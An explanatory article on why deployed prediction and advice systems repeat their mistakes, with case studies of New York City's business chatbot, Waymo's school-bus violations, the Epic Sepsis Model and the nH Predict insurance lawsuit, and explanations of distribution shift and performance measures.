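# How deployed AI systems behave when their recommendations repeatedly fail to work

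## What it means for a system's advice to keep failing

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to help them make a decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who are getting sicker, insurers to estimate how long a patient will need care, and cities to answer questions about their own rules. All of these systems are sometimes wrong. Whether a system repeats a mistake depends on whether information about the failure reaches something that can change its later advice: the model, its alert threshold, its source text, or a person with the authority to overrule it.

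New York City's chatbot for business owners is a well-documented example. The city launched it in October 2023 using a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text), which Microsoft supplied through its cloud service. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, showed that some of the chatbot's answers misstated the law. Ten Markup staff members separately asked it whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, which are public rent subsidies. It told all ten no, although buildings in New York must accept them, with rare exceptions. A business owner had already noticed errors and alerted the head of an association of restaurants and bars.

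Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problem within days and said he had passed the story to the team in charge. The city also put a stronger warning on the chatbot's page against using its responses as legal or professional advice. On 2 April 2024, a reporter for The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it said yes. The warning was on the web page but evidently not in the text the model used to compose its answers. Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) reported more false answers from the next day, including that an employer may fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment. In a Reuters test described in TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*, the chatbot again said that shops could refuse cash, days after the first investigation had exposed that error.

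The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and not consistently accurate more than two years after its launch. The city took it down by 4 February 2026, prompted by the chance to save money. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the reporting on the chatbot and suggested it as a possible saving.

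### Single errors and persistent errors

We can infer little about the next case from a single error, but a persistent error recurs in the same direction or in the same kind of case, so past errors predict future ones. The glossary of the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, uses "bias" for a similar idea, a systematic deviation in a model's predictions for certain data points or groups.

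A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the persistence of a failure depends on how often it occurs. The New York chatbot once gave a reporter from The Markup the correct answer on vouchers. But if the right and wrong answers had been equally likely, ten wrong answers in a row would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests (1 in 1,024), so the chatbot had a strong tendency towards the wrong answer.

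Systems that act without a person to accept or refuse their advice can show the same pattern. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. By mid-January 2026, the cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses 24 times since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Four of those violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, came after a November software update meant to fix the problem, and the district's lawyers counted others in November itself. A district police officer said that about 98% of people ticketed for this offence in the first semester did not get a second ticket.

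That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since a fleet on shared software meets far more buses than one driver does. Better evidence of persistence is that the same violation continued after the company had declared it fixed. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its performance had improved materially since the update. Checking that claim would require the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, as well as the number they passed.

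A bad outcome does not by itself show that the advice was wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate is 10% or more. Anyone who adopts this rule accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, because they judge missing a cancer to be nine times as bad as operating needlessly. A woman with an estimate of 10% whose tumour proves benign has gained nothing from the larger operation, but the recommendation was still right. It takes many cases to show that the advice is wrong. If 30 of 100 women with that estimate turned out to have cancer, the estimates would be systematically too low.

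Correct advice can also fail because people ignore it. If the chatbot tells a landlord that he must accept vouchers and he refuses them anyway, the chatbot is not at fault, and retraining it would change nothing. In medicine, it is harder to tell whether advice was wrong, because a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, and because the outcome may take months to appear. The New York chatbot's answers were easier to check, since anyone who knew the law could do so at once, without waiting to see what a business did with them.

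### How new cases come to differ from old ones

A system can pass its tests before release and develop a persistent error afterwards, because the cases it meets no longer resemble those it learned from. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI, criticises treating test results as proof of lasting reliability, since they estimate performance only under conditions like those of the test.

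In this section, x stands for the inputs to a model and y for the outcome it predicts. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often the outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the input, which a predictive model is trained to estimate. A distribution shift is any change in the joint probability P(x, y), which equals P(x) times P(y|x). A spam filter can undergo every kind of distribution shift. In that case, x is the text of a message, and y is whether the owner of the mailbox considers it spam.

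- Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The owner starts a business and gets many invoices, which used to be rare. An invoice with given wording is as likely to be spam as it ever was, but the filter learned from very few of them and judges them badly.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). The owner takes up running and now wants the shoe advertisements she used to delete. The messages are the same and the right answer has reversed.
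- A change in how common the event is, which the literature calls label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the look of each class, stays the same. The owner's address leaks, and spam goes from a tenth of her mail to half of it, though each piece of spam looks just like the old spam.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives examples of distribution shift in hospitals: a model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones, new clinical guidelines change the label for the same patient, or an outbreak makes a disease more common. Shifts can develop over time, but one can also occur on the first day a model is used in a different hospital.

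When P(y) changes, P(y|x) usually changes too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. If spam grows to half of all mail, a mildly suspicious message is more likely to be spam than before. This kind of change is worth distinguishing from concept drift because it is easier to correct. If P(x|y) has not changed and someone knows the new frequency of the event, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities without retraining, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. Correcting for concept drift requires gathering new outcomes and learning the new relation from them. The field uses "concept drift" loosely, though, and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change in P(x, y), including covariate shift.

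When real-world data differs from a model's training data, it tends to differ in several ways at once. *The silent trial* reports on a model for images of obstructed kidneys, which its developers tested on new patients without showing the results to the treating doctors. Performance fell steeply. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61 in the training data), more of them had the obstruction on the right side, and the images looked different even after identical processing. The developers then gave the model each patient's age and the affected side as extra inputs. This slightly improved its ability to tell the patients apart but left the other measures unchanged, so accounting for two of the differences was not enough to restore performance.

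### Measuring whether the advice is right

Studies of such systems often use five measures, and one can indicate a problem when another does not. Several depend on the alert threshold, the lowest predicted probability that triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

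AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random person with the event higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event.

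Suppose a hospital runs an alert with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, and the share who are ill later falls from 5% to 2%.

| | 5% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (60% of the ill) | 30 | 12 |
| False alerts (10% of the well) | 95 | 98 |
| All alerts | 125 | 110 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 11% |

The model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC have not changed, but staff who used to see about three false alerts for each correct one now see about eight. If the screen still shows a risk of 24% beside each alert, that figure is now persistently too high, and the Bayesian correction can fix it. The odds that an alert is correct were 30:95. The odds of being ill before any alert have fallen from 1:19 (50 people ill and 950 not) to 1:49 (20 ill and 980 not). Multiplying the old odds for an alert by 19/49 gives about 12:98,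 or a risk of 11%.

The example assumes that the model receives the same kind of data about ill patients as before. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* suggests that this is not usually true, because the frequency of a disease's different causes varies between hospitals. If the remaining causes are ones the model detects poorly, sensitivity drops too, and correcting only for the disease's overall frequency will not be enough.

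AUROC needs particular caution because it depends only on the order of the scores. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, a hypothetical suggested by Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but the model would advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. Less drastic versions of this happen in practice. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years, during which the ranking of patients held steady while calibration got worse. A hospital that watched only AUROC would have missed the decline. A high AUROC also doesn't show that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alert.

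### Where a correction can enter

News of a failure can change the model's parameters, the alert threshold, a language model's context, or whether a person overrides the advice. The cases below roughly follow this order, from a hospital alert with fixed coefficients to language models whose users tell them they are wrong. However, people who can overrule the advice come early, because they do most of the correcting when a model is fixed.

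A locked model's parameters, the numbers it learned from data, do not change in use, so the same input always gets the same output. According to the FDA glossary, locking helps ensure consistent performance, but it also means that the model repeats its mistakes. In the hospital example, no number of false alerts would change the next one. Retraining fits the model again on newer data and produces a new version, which somebody can test before it is released. Online learning updates the model while it is in use, based on the outcomes of its own decisions. This can correct failures sooner, but it also lets misleading outcomes change the model directly. Either kind of update can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle well, a problem that Guan and colleagues discuss as catastrophic forgetting.

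Users may be able to change a model's threshold even when its parameters are fixed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, notes that the performance of locked AI can still change if the user picks a different operating point. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries considered thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable. In the hospital example, a higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more sick patients. It would not fix a model that ranks patients in the wrong order.

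A language model's context is the text it receives at one step, such as its instructions, any supplied documents and the conversation so far. Changing the context can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. New York had promised information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages, and Microsoft told Offenhartz that it was working with city employees to ground the outputs in official documents. Grounding the outputs this way corrects the context, whereas the warning on the web page left the context unchanged and relied on visitors to correct the answers themselves.

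To override a recommendation, a person has to decide not to follow it. They must be able to tell that the advice is wrong, and a user who can tell might not have needed the advice. According to TechRadar, the head of the restaurant association complained that a chatbot defeats its own purpose if he must take its answers to his lawyers. The person also needs the authority to override the system. Austin's school district could see each violation on its own cameras, and in November 2025 it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, after which Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations.

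## A hospital alert with fixed coefficients: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's inflammatory response damages its own organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites government figures showing that one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Doctors treat it mainly with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors miss cases.

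Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that searches those records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and Dutta and colleagues think it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Version 1 used the same parameters at every hospital, and they did not change in response to patients' outcomes.

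### How version 1 scored patients

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. Its inputs include a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a risk. If the inputs are x₁ to xₖ and p is the estimated probability of sepsis, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

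Fitting the model means finding the values of b that best reproduce the outcomes in the training data. The penalty discourages large coefficients, which reduces the influence of patterns that arose by chance. Epic fitted the model once, with data from three health systems, and the coefficients then stayed fixed. The software calculated a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and raised an alert when the score reached the hospital's threshold.

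The model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the antibiotics appear in the record and raise the patient's next score. The resulting alert correctly identifies sepsis, but the doctor has already begun treating it.

Epic's definition of its training cases added to this. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the Michigan validation described below, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although an alert would help most when they have not yet recognised it.

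The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports an experiment measuring this effect in 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. When researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model's AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

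### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the patient had two signs of systemic inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By these criteria, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis. The researchers excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

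The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Of the flagged hospitalisations, 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not, a positive predictive value of 12%.

The alert could have sped up treatment for only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, because doctors had given antibiotics to the other 660 in good time. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183.

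Singh said that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. He also said that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals had little way to discover the disagreement themselves. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the Michigan researchers' criticism of confidential documents about model performance that have not been peer reviewed.

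Results from other hospitals were also poor. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and 922,754 hospital encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and every site scored below Epic's range. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, where AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems.

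The evidence suggests that the model failed from the start rather than deteriorating after release. Michigan's data begin in December 2018, the year of release. The training data were older, from 405,000 encounters between 2013 and 2015 according to Wong and colleagues, so some drift could have happened before the model reached any customer. But in the experiment on 77,000 adults, leaving out scores that came too late to be useful lowered measured performance from 0.87 to 0.62 for the same patients over the same period, with the same coefficients. That drop is more than large enough to account for the difference between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The variation between the nine hospitals looks like distribution shift, but of a kind that is present from the first day a hospital uses a model.

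### Covid-19 and what hospital staff could change

The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted version 1 alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, at a threshold of 6 and with at most one alert per patient per day. It aligned the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case. Three weeks before that week, the hospitals held 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they held 6,634 patients and the model produced 1,363 alerts a day. Patient numbers had fallen by 35% and alerts had risen by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and it reached 23% two weeks later.

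Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left fewer patients who were sicker on average. But if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual figure was 21%, so the hospitals must also have had more patients with high scores.

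Wong and colleagues did not measure whether those scores were accurate, so the episode is good evidence of a change in workload but only suggestive evidence that the model had become less accurate. The model may have correctly judged the risk of a patient population that now included far more people with fevers and failing lungs, which would be a covariate shift. Or signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis may now have mostly indicated Covid-19, which would be concept drift. In either case the alerts had become less useful, because many hospitals had designed their response to them around bacterial infection.

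Besides turning the alerts off, local staff could raise or lower the threshold, decide who received the alerts, and silence repeats. They could not alter the coefficients, remove antibiotics from the inputs, or train the model on a better definition of sepsis. So when nurses complained, the people who ran the alerts could adjust them but could not change the model.

In 2021, Epic defended the model by saying that the Michigan researchers had picked a low alert threshold, which would suit a rapid response team, and that a higher one would be better for attending physicians and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would still have missed at least the 67% of cases it missed at the lower one.

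Raising the alert threshold would also have delayed the remaining alerts. TechTarget reports a study in which, at thresholds from 8 to 10, the model missed more cases and clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found little better performance at the lower threshold of 6 in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

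### Version 2

Epic's correction was a new model, released in 2022. The company began work on it in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 rather than by billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection.

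The other change was that each hospital could retrain the model on its own patients, which Epic calls localisation. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham, the health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, used about 250,000. The model then stays fixed until somebody retrains it again. Dutta and colleagues checked its performance week by week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, although less than six months is a short time to look for it.

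In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had localised it. At each system, they looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then measured how many alerts were correct.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
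| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Version 1 was still running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two models on the same patients. Version 2 was better at all four sites and at every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

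A localised model still needs local testing because the same alert threshold gives different results at different hospitals. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25 when evaluating version 2. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, and more at Emory but with extra false alerts. The site with the best AUROC also didn't have the most reliable alerts. The model ranked patients more accurately at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct at MetroHealth because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

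The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a complete blood count available, because Version 2 gives unreliable scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. If we count them as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC dropped by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no decline on the Sepsis-3 definition when they cut off the scores at the order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order.

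It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from localisation, because none of the four health systems tested the model without it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model without localisation at three hospitals near Boston. Their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, well within the range of the localised versions. The new type of model and the new definition of sepsis may account for much of the improvement.

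### One patient, many alerts

All the figures for version 2 so far are calculated per hospital stay. If the score crosses the threshold on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, the stay counts as a correct alert, however many times the score crossed the threshold in between. A nurse sees each alert separately and has to decide each time whether something is happening now.

Researchers can instead judge each score by whether sepsis follows within a set number of hours. Monday's alerts then count as false. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold, and staff would have had to deal with between 24 and 69 such scores to find one case. That number fell to between 21 and 35 when they allowed 12 hours, and to between 4 and 8 when they counted sepsis at any time in the rest of the stay.

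Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same 31,951 hospitalisations per patient and per prediction, with a threshold of 25 and a window of eight hours. The per-patient method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each correct one. The per-prediction method gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each correct one.

They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, against nearly seven days for those with it, so there was little time for a false alarm. The method also uses the time sepsis began to choose which scores to count, and staff don't know that time in advance. Judging each prediction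 separately avoids this, though the results depend on the time window the researchers choose. The per-patient figures may still be more relevant for a decision that staff make once, such as putting a patient on a watchlist.

Too many false or redundant alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts, including correct ones. This is roughly the opposite of automation bias, in which people accept advice that other evidence contradicts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a large health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The paper attributes this to fatigue and workload as well as to the model's faults.

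Many hospitals try to reduce the burden of alerts by silencing repeats for the same patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an 8-hour silence at their four sites. It cut the total number of alerts substantially, but the proportion that were correct remained low because silencing repeats does not improve the score that triggers them.

Silencing repeat alerts can also hide correct ones. Suppose an alert counts as correct only if sepsis begins within the next 8 hours, and each alert is followed by 8 hours of silence. If a patient's score first crosses the threshold at 9 p.m. and sepsis begins at 6 a.m., the first alert is an hour too early and counts as false. Any alert after 10 p.m. would be correct, but the system stays silent until 5 a.m. When Tuttle and colleagues added an 8-hour silence to their per-prediction analysis, the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53,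 which is close to chance. They think early false alarms, common in patients who later develop sepsis, were suppressing the later warnings. This was a simulation with an unlocalised model in one health system, and it could not account for the possibility that a nurse who had answered the first alert might still be watching the patient.

### Which patients had sepsis?

Whether an alert was correct depends on the definition of sepsis, and several are in use. Dutta and colleagues ran a localised version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and scored the same predictions against three of these definitions.

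| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; training target of version 2 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

Sepsis-3 yields more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. An alert for a patient who has some organ dysfunction and gets only a short course of antibiotics may be correct under Sepsis-3 but false under the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which requires sustained treatment. The model's AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but a larger share of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because it counts more patients as having sepsis. False alarms were common under all three definitions. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, about 11% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

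This helps explain the disagreement over version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for that version, at the top of the range Epic had claimed. Patel and colleagues did not include this study in their pooled estimate. The study also reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alert was introduced, the only sign so far that the Epic model may improve outcomes. Dutta and colleagues give this result little weight. The study compared patients before and after the change, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers its death rate even if treatment hasn't improved.

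A hospital that wants to know whether its alert is failing therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis first and keep to it. Otherwise, a change in how staff record or code sepsis could look like a change in the model. All three definitions also leave room for error. For example, Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, depends on doctors having ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as false.

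### The hospitals that kept version 1

Epic responded to the 2026 meta-analysis by pointing out that most of the studies in it concerned first-generation models. A spokesperson also told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the current sepsis model has localisation built in, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise models locally. This is a fair description of Epic's current product, which did perform better in the four-site validation.

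But many organisations kept using version 1 after Epic released the better model. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organisations were running version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were running version 2. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1. Neither paper explains why those organisations had not switched. Switching takes some effort. A hospital needs tens of thousands of past encounters to localise version 2, and must then find a new threshold, because version 1's threshold of 6 has no particular meaning on version 2's scale.

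Knowing about the failure did not bring quick change either. Michigan Medicine paused its alerts in 2020, and its own researchers reported in 2021 that version 1 missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. But version 1 was still triggering live alerts there when the hospital replaced it with version 2 in November 2024.

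## People who can overrule the system: nH Predict and trials with doctors

A nurse can ignore a sepsis alert that looks wrong, but a patient whose insurer uses a prediction when deciding how long to pay for care depends on the insurer's staff or an appeal body to overrule it. The dispute over nH Predict concerns this kind of prediction. The tool comes from naviHealth, which manages patients' care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer, began using naviHealth's services in 2019 and bought the company in 2020.

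Families of patients in Medicare Advantage plans sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Through these plans, private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies this, and the court has not yet decided who is right.

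### What nH Predict estimates and who decides

According to the plaintiffs, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care and when they can go home by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) presents it as a planning tool. Its outputs include the expected length of stay in a skilled nursing facility, the function the patient will probably regain there, and the help they will need after discharge.

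The two sides disagree about how staff had to treat these estimates. According to Healthcare Finance News, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT suggested that UnitedHealth had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the goal presumably applied to an average over many patients. If so, an employee who let one patient stay longer than predicted would have to end another patient's stay early to meet the goal.

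UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both the 1% target and the discipline. The company says naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that more care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians who serve as medical directors. The company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

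Even if all of this is true, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. If the tool underestimates a stay, the review may come too early and send the case to a physician sooner, even if that physician never sees the estimate. Each extra review is another chance of a wrong denial. It is not publicly known whether or how often this happened.

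The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the tool together, so the increase does not show which of them was responsible. There is some reason to suspect the contractor, naviHealth. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, higher rates than those of insurers' own staff or other contractors. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either type of facility.

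The lawsuit may never establish whether nH Predict is accurate. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law pre-empts them, leaving two claims based on contract. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the two remaining claims concern whether it kept that promise.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company rewarded and disciplined the relevant staff. As of early September 2026, the court had not certified a class, so the case still covered only the named patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and required the case to be ready for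 trial by December 2027. Those dates may move, because *Minute Entry* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines.

### What reversed appeals can show

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. They base this figure on their allegation that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials, not on a comparison of predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, citing a brief by the health policy organisation KFF about Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth denies the 90% figure and says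 it appears to describe the whole market.

Suppose, though, that both rates are right and an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. The insurer knows of 180 errors, but nobody has tested the other 99,800 denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the untested denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

The 90% would apply to the untested denials only if the people who appeal were typical of everyone refused, and they probably are not. A patient has more reason to appeal if the denial is obviously wrong, or if a doctor or family member is willing to help. If we assume that every appeal reaches the right answer, we can calculate how strong this selection would have to be for any given share e of denials that are wrong. Patients appealed 180 of the 100,000e wrong denials and 20 of the 100,000(1 − e) correct ones. Dividing the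 appeal rate for wrong denials by the rate for correct ones gives 9(1 − e)/e.

| Share of denials that are wrong | How many times likelier a wrongly denied patient is to appeal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 5% | 171 |

Every row of the table is consistent with the 180 reversals. An error rate of 5% would require patients with a good case to appeal vastly more often than others, but a rate of 50% would require them to appeal only nine times as often, which is easy to believe.

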